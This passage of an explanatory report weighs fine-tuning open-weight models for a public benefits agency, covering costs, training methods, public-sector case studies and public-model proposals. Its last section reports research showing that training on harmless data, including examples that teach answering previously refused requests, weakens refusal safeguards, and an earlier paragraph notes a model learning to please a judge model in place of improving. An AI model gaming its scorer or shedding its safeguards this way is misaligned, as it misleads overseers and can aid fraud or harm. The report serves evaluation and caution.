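| Run at 16 bits | 60 GB | One 80 GB accelerator, or two for long files |
| Train an adapter on 4-bit weights | About 17 GB | One 48 GB card |
| Train an adapter on 16-bit weights | About 62 GB | Two 80 GB accelerators |
| Fine-tune fully | 480 GB | Eight 80 GB accelerators |

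Working memory holds the text and intermediate results, and it grows with the length of the examples. Six 80-gigabyte accelerators would have exactly 480 gigabytes, leaving no room for working memory, which is why the figure is eight. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters on two H100s in about 30 minutes. That is consistent with this estimate, by which the model needs 128 gigabytes, since the two H100s have 160 gigabytes in total.

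QLoRA, which trains adapters on 4-bit weights, seems to lose little quality. *Point of Order* (2025) compared it with ordinary LoRA on transcripts of local government meetings and found large memory savings and no consistent difference in the results. For narrow jobs, the agency may not need a model with 30 billion weights. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and trained adapters for some of them within the limits of a single L4, a modest data-centre card. Some became usable for structured tasks such as extracting a field from a form.

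Renting the machines for a training run is cheap. In November 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, quoted mySociety about $0.80 an hour for a server that could run a 7-billion-parameter model and $2 for one that could run a 13-billion-parameter model. If an 80-gigabyte accelerator costs $3 an hour, full fine-tuning on eight of them for four hours would cost $96, and running two all year to handle letters would cost about $52,600. Prices vary a great deal between providers, so the agency would need to redo these sums with its own quote.

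Training an adapter also takes less computing than full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, puts the figure at about 67% of what full fine-tuning needs. Full fine-tuning takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training an adapter skips the two that would calculate changes to the fixed weights.

### Preferences and rewards

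Caseworkers often find it easier to pick the better of two letters than to write a perfect one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these choices. It makes the preferred letter more probable relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before DPO.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) applied this to simulated customer complaints. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on hand-picked good conversations. They then had the model produce more answers and built pairs from these to target its remaining weaknesses. The resulting model matched or beat much larger general models on several measures and gave away less compensation. Real complainants might be harder to satisfy than the simulated ones.

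Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of pairs. The model writes several letters for the same case, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the letters that score above average more probable. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Scores give an adapter little information to store. If each attempt is marked only right or wrong, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

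A program can check whether a letter gives the right deadline, but it can't easily check whether the letter is kind or clear. If the agency uses another model to score those qualities, its own model may learn to write letters that score well without being kinder or clearer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans by scoring them against lists of criteria. The paper reports gains of 10–15%, enough to match the much larger Grok-4-Thinking, though GPT-5-Thinking still did much better. Other models did the scoring, so some of the gain could come from learning what those models score highly rather than from writing better plans.

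### Continued pretraining

The most demanding method is to train the model further in the way it was first trained, by having it predict the next token in large amounts of raw text, such as statutes, manuals and past decisions. This can help with an unfamiliar language or a technical vocabulary. Training the agency's model on a billion tokens would take about 125 accelerator-hours, assuming each accelerator performs 400 trillion operations a second, so the computing is affordable. But few agencies have a billion tokens of suitable text, and the model may lose some of its ability to follow instructions, which the agency would then have to restore.

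*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, argues that specialised text works best when it is included early in training. In its tests on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, models that saw such text during their original pretraining needed up to 1.75 times fewer tokens to reach the same performance, and forgot less during later fine-tuning. An agency that downloads a finished model can't change its original pretraining, but it can mix general text into its own training to limit forgetting.

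Cities face a similar shortage of data for languages that commercial tools neglect. Data & Society's *What If Municipal Governments Built Their Own AI Models?* gives the example of Boston, where many residents speak Cape Verdean Creole, which Google's free translation tools don't support. Google's platform needs more than 30,000 translated pairs to improve its model meaningfully, and local governments together might supply only 1,000. Data & Society suggests using such a small collection to improve an existing system instead of training a new one.

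### Compression and distillation

Quantization, which saves memory, also changes a model's behaviour. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. The software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, offers two versions at roughly 4 bits. They take up 16.8 and 19.7 gigabytes, more than the theoretical 15, partly because the scales need space. Meta measured average losses of 1.0% and 0.2% across 15 benchmarks.

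A 1% average loss could still mean a much larger loss on appeal deadlines. Rounding can also erase part of the agency's fine-tuning, because some of the small adjustments to the weights may be smaller than the rounding step. If the agency merges its adapter into the weights and then compresses the result, it has to test the compressed file.

Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark, so Glimmer may have inherited some of Spark's mistakes along with its skills. The agency would be doing a simple form of distillation if it had a commercial model write its training letters. It should first check whether the vendor's terms allow that. It should also have caseworkers correct the letters, or its own model will learn the commercial model's errors.

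### When fine-tuning has helped

*NEIGHBOR* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) offers the most useful comparison for a public service because it kept the tools the same and changed only the training. The system answers residents' questions about repairs, charges and procedures in a district of a large East Asian city. The researchers used eight Nvidia B200 accelerators to train a rank-32 adapter on 7,824 examples for Qwen3-235B, a model almost eight times the size of the agency's. The examples taught it to acknowledge the resident's concern, give ordered steps, attribute facts to a record, avoid unauthorised promises and refer people to staff. An expert then rated answers to 50 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written them.

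The unmodified model scored 5.10 without tools and 5.86 with access to documents and residents' records. Fine-tuning raised the second score to 7.74, with better answers to 46 of the 50 questions. The tools had already removed the worst errors, such as invented contact details, which the expert found in 12% of the unmodified model's answers without tools and in none with them. Fifty answers are too few to show that such errors are gone, however. When a test of n answers finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about

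3 ÷ n

at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 6% here.

The expert compared each answer with a reference from the same collection as the training examples, so some of the gain may reflect similarity in style to the references. The study also did not test how much a fuller prompt would have achieved. Still, a gain of almost two points with identical tools is large, and it came more from teaching the model habits than from teaching it facts.

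Yang and colleagues also had a language model score the same answers. It ranked the systems much as the expert did, but it scored answers based on records 1–2 points lower than the expert did, because it treated any specific detail that wasn't in the reference answer as invented. An agency that used such a judge for reinforcement learning could train its model to leave out claimants' correct balances.

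Small trained models also do well at sorting text into categories. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) trained a small model on 170,623 terrorist incidents from before 2017 to assign later incidents to nine types of attack. Training took about four hours on one A100. Meher compared the model with two other trained models and six general ones on a sample of 2,000 incidents.

| Model | Specialised training? | Accuracy |
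|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT (110 million parameters) | Yes, including pretraining on conflict text | 79.7% |
| Confli-mBERT (177 million) | Yes, fine-tuning only | 75.8% |
| ConflLlama (8 billion) | Yes | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | No | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | No | 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | No | 31.1% |

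The general models got a list of categories but no examples, so they had to guess how the database's coders distinguish an assassination from an armed assault. A few examples in the prompt might have closed some of the gap. Fine-tuning also did poorly on rare types of attack. On hijackings, the model with fine-tuning only scored 0.37 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the one with specialised pretraining scored 0.70. A benefits agency would have the same trouble with types of letter it sends only twice a year.

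Two earlier studies had similar results. In *ModelCitizens*, fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at recognising toxic posts from 64.3% to 75.2%, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o. In *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for small models on 2,500 questions about Chinese and English government policies. On 558 other questions, their 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4-series models on several tasks. But language models had helped write the questions and judged the answers, and the GPT-4 series was already old by then.

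### When retrieval or a general model did better

Trained models can fail badly when new cases differ from those they were trained on. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) studied software that assigns one of several hundred official codes to a job description such as "factory chief". Earlier tools, most of them trained on coded examples, reached 46–79% accuracy on data like their own. On outside data, three of them reached only 17–26%.

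The researchers tried retrieval with a general model instead. Their system finds 30 candidate codes in the official index, narrows them to five, and has the model choose. It got 42.6% right on 36,062 job descriptions not used to train it, while two teams of human coders agreed 51–56% of the time. It beat three existing tools on the same data, though those tools used only job titles and it also used the other details people had given. Its mistakes often involved local conventions. For instance, it got only 2.3% of "directors and chief executives" right because the code depends on company size, which few descriptions give.

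For at least one medical task, retrieval seems to make specialised training unnecessary. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of reviews that combine many medical studies. Google's MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, did better than ordinary Gemma when neither had the source material. When both were given it, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) trained two models on people's judgments about fair ways to divide resources. The accuracy of Gemma-3-27B fell by more than 40% on some questions, and Microsoft's Phi-4-14B improved on others only by giving the most common human answer every time. The researchers attribute these results to a dataset that was too small. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 did worse than the general version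 on two tests of medical jargon and was overconfident about specialist terms.

Fine-tuning seems to work best when an institution has plenty of good examples, expects new cases to resemble them, and wants the model to follow a convention. Letters fit this description reasonably well. But these comparisons mostly used older, smaller or cheaper general models, and none tested a fine-tuned small model against the strongest general models of late 2026. *Looking at local AI models*, by the government technology contractor Nava, cites research in which small trained models beat larger ones, but lists their performance against frontier models as an open question.

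### The benefits agency's project

The agency should write its test before it trains anything. Suppose caseworkers invent 800 households and write the correct letter for each. At 20 minutes a letter, this is almost seven weeks of work for one person. They keep 200 of the cases out of training and use them as the test, with the correct amounts, deadlines and legal wording recorded for each.

**Choosing a base model.** Public benchmarks can help draw up a shortlist. *MÖVE* (2026), for example, tests open models for the German public sector and puts those small enough for a good laptop in a separate group. Developers' own tables can show trade-offs that matter for case files. In Meta's comparison, Muse Glimmer scored 80.0 on a test with long documents, against 68.3 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but did worse on a privacy test, with 26.4 against Gemma's 12.1 (lower is better). The agency should test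 both models on its 200 cases, with good instructions and retrieval. If the letters are good enough, it can skip training.

Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence allowing modification and commercial use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls this an improvement on the licences Meta wrote for its older Llama models. The agency's lawyers should still check what the licence requires if the agency shares its modified model with another state.

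**Preparing the data.** Each training example needs the household's facts in the prompt and a letter that uses only those facts. If a letter mentions a rent increase that isn't in the prompt, training on it teaches the model to invent details. Yang and colleagues cleaned the POLIS-Bench data by automatically removing incomplete and duplicate items, then checking a sample by hand. The same method would suit the agency. The agency should also remove outdated rules and look for near-copies of the test cases, because a test household that differs from a training household only in its surname would make the model look better than it is.

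**Training.** The agency trains a rank-16 adapter on 540 letters and keeps 60 to monitor progress. With 4,500 tokens per example and three passes through the set, the run takes about 40 minutes on one accelerator. Staff should stop training if the loss starts rising on the 60 letters while still falling on the 540, because the model is then memorising. Ten attempts with different settings, each taking an hour on two accelerators, would cost $60 at $3 per accelerator-hour, far less than the caseworkers' seven weeks of work.

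The agency tests the adapted model against the unmodified one, giving both the same instructions, retrieved passages and compression. The test cases describe invented households, so the agency can also send them to a large commercial model without exposing anyone's data. A program checks the amounts and deadlines, and caseworkers rank the letters without knowing which model wrote them. If the adapted model makes no deadline errors in 200 letters, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%, so someone should keep reading the letters before they go out. The test should also include unrelated tasks and some harmful requests, because even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safeguards.

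**Deployment.** The agency then repeats the test on the real server, where settings can cause new failures. Meta warns that one common program for running Glimmer divides its total text allowance among simultaneous requests. With 131,072 tokens and four requests, each gets 32,768, and a request that runs out returns no answer and no error message. The agency would be sensible to start with one office and keep the adapter separate from the base model, so that staff can switch the adapter off if the letters get worse.

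**Starting again with a new base model.** An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes Meta's release of a more powerful model two months after Glimmer, with software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The agency doesn't have to adopt every release, but it can test a promising one by running the 200 cases on it without an adapter. If the letters are better than those from the old adapted model, the new model doesn't need an adapter. Otherwise, the agency can train a new one on the same 600 letters, after updating any that reflect old rules. Data & Society advises governments to budget for staff who deploy and continually evaluate a model as well as those who build it, and to pool these costs. Several states could share the invented letters, though each would have to add its own deadlines.

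## What have states, cities and universities built with open models?

Few public bodies have retrained an open-weight model. Most run the weights as released and use retrieval to supply local information, although their descriptions can suggest that they retrained the model. UC San Diego's staff overview, *TritonGPT*, attributes the campus assistant's knowledge to "its training on extensive public-facing university information". The university's more detailed *Trust, privacy and hosting* describes a search of approved sources each time someone asks a question, and adds that the model "was not trained on private campus content". Both statements could be true, since one concerns public pages and the other private content, but the builders describe indexing and searching websites, which is retrieval rather than training.

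Anyone who wants to copy such a project needs to know which it was, because a fine-tuned model needs safety tests of its own.

| Body | Base model | Weights | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California San Diego | Meta's Llama, among others | Unchanged, with retrieval | Assistant for staff and students |
| Purdue University | More than ten open models | Apparently unchanged | Chat and research service |
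| North Dakota Legislative Council | Llama 3.2 | Apparently unchanged | Summaries of bills |
| Santa Clara County, California | A Mistral model | Fine-tuned by Stanford | Finding racist clauses in property deeds |
| mySociety, a British charity | Llama | Fine-tuned | Flagging immigration correspondence |
| France's digital directorate, DINUM | A Mistral derivative | Fine-tuned to work with retrieval | Answers from official documents |

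### TritonGPT at UC San Diego

In 2023 the university's chancellor asked its IT department to use generative AI for administrative work, and development began that June. Government Technology's *Meet TritonGPT* describes a pilot with 400 people that grew within six months into a service for 37,000 faculty, staff and student employees. Other students had to wait until June 2025 because the chief information officer, Vince Kellen, wanted better safety mechanisms first.

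Staff use TritonGPT to summarise documents, draft job descriptions and ask about university policy. Its answers about policy cite the source documents so that staff can check them. The university built a separate tool for questions about figures, which three of its managers explain in EDUCAUSE Review's *Ushering in a New Era of AI-Driven Data Insights*. A fund manager might ask, for example, how research spending from each funding source has changed over three quarters. The model translates the question into a database query, using a list that matches phrases such as "research spending" to the right fields. The system then checks which data the manager may see, retrieves the permitted data and calculates the answer. The permission check, the most important step, relies on the university's existing security rules rather than the model's judgment.

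UC San Diego's TritonGPT service runs on campus, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The university's *TritonGPT Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists Llama Scout as the default and an open-weight OpenAI model as an alternative, both on the university's machines. It also lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which run in Microsoft's cloud, and recommends GPT-5 for advanced analysis. A single gateway passes each request to an approved model, so the university can replace a model without rebuilding every application. UC San Diego says the campus-hosted models are the free default for most work.

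The university limits what people may enter into TritonGPT, even though it runs on the university's own machines. The university sorts information into four protection levels and has approved TritonGPT for the lowest three. The third level includes student records. Nobody may enter information from the fourth, which includes protected health information and Social Security numbers. A benefits agency that copied this design and its limits could use it for policy questions but not for most of its case files.

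The university has since let staff build their own tools on the same gateway. Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026) describes one, a check-in program for the campus passport office that replaced a commercial product. UC San Diego's *TritonGPT is Here and Ready to Help* (2025) explains that the university also earns revenue by running branded versions for UC Berkeley, San Diego State University and two other institutions. The press list in UC San Diego's *Higher Ed AI Playbook* includes a student newspaper's report that the union for graduate instructors at Berkeley alleged that the chatbot there violated workers' rights.

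Nearly all the published results come from the people who built TritonGPT. The three managers report that heavy users spend 60% less time drafting job descriptions and that, in early tests, editing non-disclosure agreements took 70% less time. Kellen had earlier said that the time for a job description fell from half an hour to five minutes, which would be an 83% reduction. Neither account explains how the time was measured. The managers also say that several language models review answers for errors and bias, but give no error rate from before or after the review. There is good evidence that many employees find TritonGPT useful, since they choose to use it and about a quarter of users did so daily in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that its answers are right.

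### CENIC AIR

Most colleges couldn't do what UC San Diego did. Bruch (2026), in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*, quotes the supercomputer center's director, Frank Würthwein, who counts only 14 research-intensive universities among more than 400 accredited institutions in California. Those 14 might be able to afford administrators, security specialists and support staff for their own AI machines. The other 96.5% can pay for a commercial cloud, share machines, or go without.

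CENIC AIR (Artificial Intelligence Resource) is a shared computing resource from CENIC, the nonprofit network that connects California's schools and universities to the internet. As of March 2026, it had 1,044 GPUs, 14,604 CPU cores and more than ten petabytes of storage, spread over more than 20 campuses. It grew out of the National Research Platform, a national network for researchers. Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses* describes that platform as free for academic researchers and students.

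Each college buys its own equipment and keeps it on site. CENIC and the supercomputer center operate all of it and handle security and user support. Users package each program in a container with everything it needs to run, and central software assigns the containers to machines. A small college can therefore contribute one server without hiring someone to run it.

The arrangement divides the work well, but a college that owns a server still depends on CENIC to patch it and decide who can log in. If the college wanted to put federal tax data or CUI on the machine, the rules for that data would also apply to CENIC's administrators. The number of people the network could serve can't be judged from its GPU count, because a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory counts the same as an accelerator with 80. CENIC AIR also isn't mainly a chatbot service, and one of its best-known projects collects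 soil and air readings from a vineyard.

California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request* asks the state to extend CENIC AIR to all 116 community colleges in the 2027–28 budget. It requests a one-time $9 million for hardware suited to inference and $12 million a year for hosting, power, staff, maintenance, training and governance. News reports combine the two amounts as $21 million. The five-year total would be $69 million, with 13% going to hardware.

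The colleges expect to run AI "at a fraction of the cost of commercial solutions" and to avoid sending students' data to vendors. An adviser to their chancellor accepts that Cal State's contract bars OpenAI from training on student data but worries that "somehow it's going to leak" (CalMatters, quoted in Whalen, 2026, *Why are California universities building data centers?*). That fear is understandable, but self-hosting mostly shifts the risk to the colleges' own servers, which can also leak data if they are poorly patched.

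The budget request is less convincing on results. It states that AI tutoring tools have cut failure rates in basic mathematics from 35% to 11%, but doesn't name the college, the tool or the comparison group. A better-prepared class or a different exam could explain a drop that large. The drop also doesn't show that it matters where the model runs, because a college could buy the same tutor from a vendor.

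### Is self-hosting cheaper?

Kellen said in 2024 that TritonGPT was "engineered at one-tenth" of a commercial price of about $30 per user per month. That suggests $3 per user per month, or about $1.3 million a year for 37,000 people. If the $3 is an average over everyone with access, and a quarter of them use the service daily, the cost is about $12 a month per daily user. In Ithaka S+R's earlier interview, *How Can Universities Create AI Tools for their Communities?*, the team forecast a saving of only 40% over three years compared with similar cloud services. The team used TritonGPT to help write some of its answers. The two estimates are based on different commercial alternatives, which is probably why they differ so much.

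Those alternatives have since become cheaper. In November 2026, the University of California announced a new ChatGPT agreement worth $1.2 million (LAist, *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Its previous contract had a minimum of $10 per user per month (CalMatters in inewsource, *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, 2026). California State University had paid OpenAI $17 million the year before (Piedmont Exedra, *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*).

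| Service | Basis of the estimate | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| TritonGPT, 2024 | $3 a month per user | $36 a year |
| UC's earlier ChatGPT contract | Minimum of $10 a month per user | $120 a year |
| Cal State's ChatGPT deal | $17 million, nearly 500,000 students | About $34 for the contract |
| UC's new ChatGPT agreement | $1.2 million, about 300,000 students | About $4 for the agreement |
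| Community colleges' plan, after the first year | $12 million a year, 2.2 million students | About $5.50 a year |

These figures don't show that self-hosting is cheaper. TritonGPT's old estimate is lower than UC's earlier price but far higher than its new one, though UC hadn't finalised the purchasing terms when it announced the new deal. The community colleges' plan looks cheap partly because it would buy little hardware for the number of students. If an accelerator and its share of a server cost $40,000, $9 million would buy 225 of them, or one for about every 9,800 students. That might be enough for occasional tutoring, but probably not for peak demand across the college system before exams.

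The comparison could also change quickly. A vendor that sells access for $4 a student may be trying to win customers before raising the price, as ProPublica warned about the federal government's one-dollar chatbots. UC San Diego is reasonably protected because its gateway can send routine work to the university's own machines if a vendor's price goes up, which gives it more bargaining power than an institution without machines.

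### Agencies that run or retrain open models

North Dakota's Legislative Council, which does research and drafting for state lawmakers, summarises more than a thousand bills each session. It uses Meta's Llama 3.2 for first drafts, and Wolsky, in *North Dakota Legislative Council adopts Meta AI to speed bill summarizations*, reports that the job now takes hours instead of months. An official told Prairie Public (2025), the state's public broadcaster, that staff check and edit every summary, but the reported time may not include that work. The council seems to use the released model without further training, which makes sense for this task because the model can read the full text of each bill.

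Purdue University runs more than ten open models for over 1,000 users, entirely on its own machines. Rodenbeck and colleagues (2025), who built the service, explain in *Providing On-Prem GenAI Inference Services to a Campus Community* that researchers kept asking for help with particular models, and that setting up each one separately took too much staff time. Purdue built a central service from open-source software instead of buying one. The service offers users a choice of models but doesn't customize any of them for Purdue.

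Santa Clara County has the clearest example of fine-tuning for a government agency. Many old American deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that forbade selling or renting a home to people of certain races. These covenants have been unenforceable for decades, but California requires its counties to find and strike them out. Santa Clara County has 24 million records, and Surani and colleagues estimate in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) that reading them all by hand could take about 160 years and cost over $22 million.

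Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with government agencies, fine-tuned a Mistral model to recognise the clauses, using examples it collected from eight counties across the country, according to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The county supplied the records and worked with the researchers, but its staff didn't train the model. The model then processed 7.2 million pages of deeds from 1907 to 1978.

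StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, reported the researchers' first comparison of costs. Reviewing the pages would have cost $1.4 million by hand, $47,944 with GPT-4 Turbo and $13,634 with GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned model cost $258 and was far more accurate. The later journal version puts the fine-tuned model's cost at $356 for seven days' work. That is $2.12 an hour, roughly the rent of one accelerator, so it can't include the pay of the researchers who gathered the examples and trained the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are old, and a cheap general model from 2026 would probably narrow the gap.

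The project is still strong evidence for fine-tuning on jobs like this one, with millions of similar pages, a yes-or-no question, and examples from other counties that resembled the new cases. The deeds were also public records, so Stanford could work on them without the confidentiality rules that cover tax or medical files. RegLab estimates that the model saved 86,500 hours of manual work, or about 43 seconds a page. That saving didn't free up existing staff time, because the county could hardly have attempted the job by hand.

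Confirmed cases of a state or city agency fine-tuning an open model with its own staff are hard to find. mySociety fine-tuned Llama to flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its British freedom of information website, but mySociety is a charity. In 2024 the French national directorate DINUM published Guillaume Tell, a model with about 7 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned to answer from retrieved documents and cite its sources. Other public bodies can download the weights and modify them further. The benefits agency could likewise combine fine-tuning and retrieval for its letters.

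### California's CalCompute and New York's Empire AI

California is paying for a closed model but has not funded CalCompute, its proposed public computing service. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the governor announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. CalCompute dates from a 2025 state law on AI safety. The state's Government Operations Agency was supposed to assemble a consortium of experts to plan it, but the state left CalCompute out of the budget during a review in May.

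An independent group that had been working with the agency formed the consortium itself, with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to report by 1 January 2027 on which institutions have computing capacity and which need it. So far CalCompute is only a study of computers that other institutions own. In November the agency recommended making it a publicly owned service that would let independent researchers test advanced models. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay outside organisations to verify their safety. That could spare CalCompute a yearly budget fight, but its income would depend on developers paying for verification.

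New York, by contrast, funded shared computing for university researchers. In January 2024 its governor announced Empire AI, a consortium of universities with a computing centre in Buffalo and more than $400 million in funding. Up to $275 million was to come from the state and the rest from the universities and private donors. Few of the universities could buy such machines alone. Empire AI doesn't provide local governments with a model or a help desk, so they would still need to find a model and someone to run it.

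### The proposal for a public model

Several writers want governments to build AI models as well as buy computing hardware. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the US government should own computing capacity and employ people who can develop AI, because it otherwise depends on a handful of companies. Those companies may raise prices, make it hard to switch suppliers or have interests that conflict with the public's. In *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024), Nathan Sanders, Bruce Schneier and Norman Eisen argue on democratic grounds that public bodies should develop models under political oversight and offer them to everyone alongside commercial ones.

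*Public AI*, a 2025 white paper by Felix Sieker, Alek Tarkowski and colleagues for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that open-source releases are not enough. A company that releases weights keeps the data and computing power that produced them, so anyone who depends on those weights also depends on the company's willingness to release the next set. The paper recommends that public institutions pay for computing, shared data and at least one fully open model near the frontier.

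The version of the proposal most useful to local government would have a public body train a base model and publish its weights, data and code. Government data centres would host the model for agencies that can't run a server, and states, cities and universities would train their own adapters. The benefits agency could search the training data to check whether the model had learned another state's income limits, and it could run its adapter on a public server instead of buying its own.

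Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) describes how EleutherAI, a nonprofit, built models from scratch to study how to keep a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. The group could not have run that experiment on a commercial model, because it had to control what the model learned from the start. Hanna Hajishirzi, who works on open models at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, told Marketplace that this kind of access should extend beyond a few nonprofits and universities.

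In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, and anyone may adapt the weights. mySociety is interested in using Apertus for freedom of information websites abroad because the model's training data covers a wider range of languages. The release does not include the help that a small town would need to use the model.

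### Cost, staff, politics and pace

Critics of a public model can fairly ask why taxpayers should pay for something that companies give away. Training the larger version of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens took about

6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At 400 trillion operations a second, that is 4.4 million accelerator-hours, or $13 million at $3 an hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute to develop fully open models for science, which is a more realistic budget. A federal government could easily afford that, but a city couldn't. The money would also cover only one generation of models, and a public body would have to keep spending to keep its models useful.

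Supporters reply that companies release free weights for commercial reasons and could stop. Many of the strongest models are also Chinese, and some public bodies can't or won't use them. These concerns are reasonable for future models, but less so for the copy the benefits agency already has.

**Staff** may be scarcer than money. People who can train a large model earn far more at AI companies than on government pay scales, and judging by Würthwein's count, most colleges can't even staff a server. CENIC AIR partly addresses this shortage because one expert team can run machines for many campuses, but it isn't evidence that a public body could hire a team to build a competitive model.

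**Political control** worries people who don't trust whoever is in office. In July 2025 the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A government that trains its own model could impose its view of neutrality directly, by choosing the training data or rewarding certain answers. Supporters point out that voters can see and contest a public body's choices, and that outsiders can test published weights for bias. A state could also keep an older copy if it disliked a new version. These safeguards protect a state that hosts the model itself, but they are weaker for a small agency on the central service, where the operator can change the model or its standing instructions. Politicians can also exert control through budgets, which affected CalCompute before it had any machines.

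Private models also improve faster than public procurement moves. UC San Diego, which has more experience with open models than most universities, still sends its hardest questions to OpenAI's. mySociety found an open 7-billion-parameter model slower and more awkward to use than OpenAI's service, and expects open models always to lag slightly behind the best closed ones. It uses them anyway, because a model on a laptop can process survey responses that contain personal information without sending them to anyone. Many public jobs need a model that is good enough and can run where the data is kept, which is the best answer to the problem of pace. The agency can use its 200 test cases to learn whether a given model is good enough for benefit letters, and it can test Apertus as easily as Llama or Gemma.

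## Does ordinary fine-tuning weaken a model's safeguards?

Training on harmless examples can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Well-known experiments from 2023 found that it weakened safeguards substantially. Tests of newer models have mostly found small effects, with exceptions that matter to the benefits agency. Tse and colleagues list this weakening among the accident risks of open weights, because the people doing the training do not intend it and may never notice.

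### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained each model for one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the worst rating.

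| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not applicable | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting figures vary because each collection came with its own standing instructions. Qi and colleagues kept each collection's instructions the same before and after training, so the instructions can't explain the increases.

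Training with a higher learning rate or fewer examples per adjustment generally weakened the safeguards more. Extra passes through the data didn't necessarily weaken them further. In both models, safeguards weakened most on malware, economic harm, political campaigning and fraud, the last of which is a concern for a benefits agency.

### Newer models and harmless data

Three years later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that fine-tuning on similar data barely weakened safeguards. They trained two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Afterwards, the average harm rating on a standard set of harmful requests was between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The difference from 2023 may be due to better safety training or to less fine-tuning, since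 the full Alpaca collection has about 52,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues did weaken the same models with other harmless data, which trained them to answer requests they would previously have refused. Ratings rose to between 1.9 and 2.8 across three tests, although an automatic check found nothing harmful in the training examples. An agency could accidentally do a mild version of this if its base model often refuses to process case notes about overdoses or domestic violence, and staff train it on letters that handle those subjects properly. Each letter is harmless, but training on it would tend to make the model refuse less often.

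The largest recent comparison also suggests that fine-tuning on good examples does little harm. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 sets of flawed examples. For 12 of the sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also reports safety losses in models that process sound.

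### Fine-tunes that people share online

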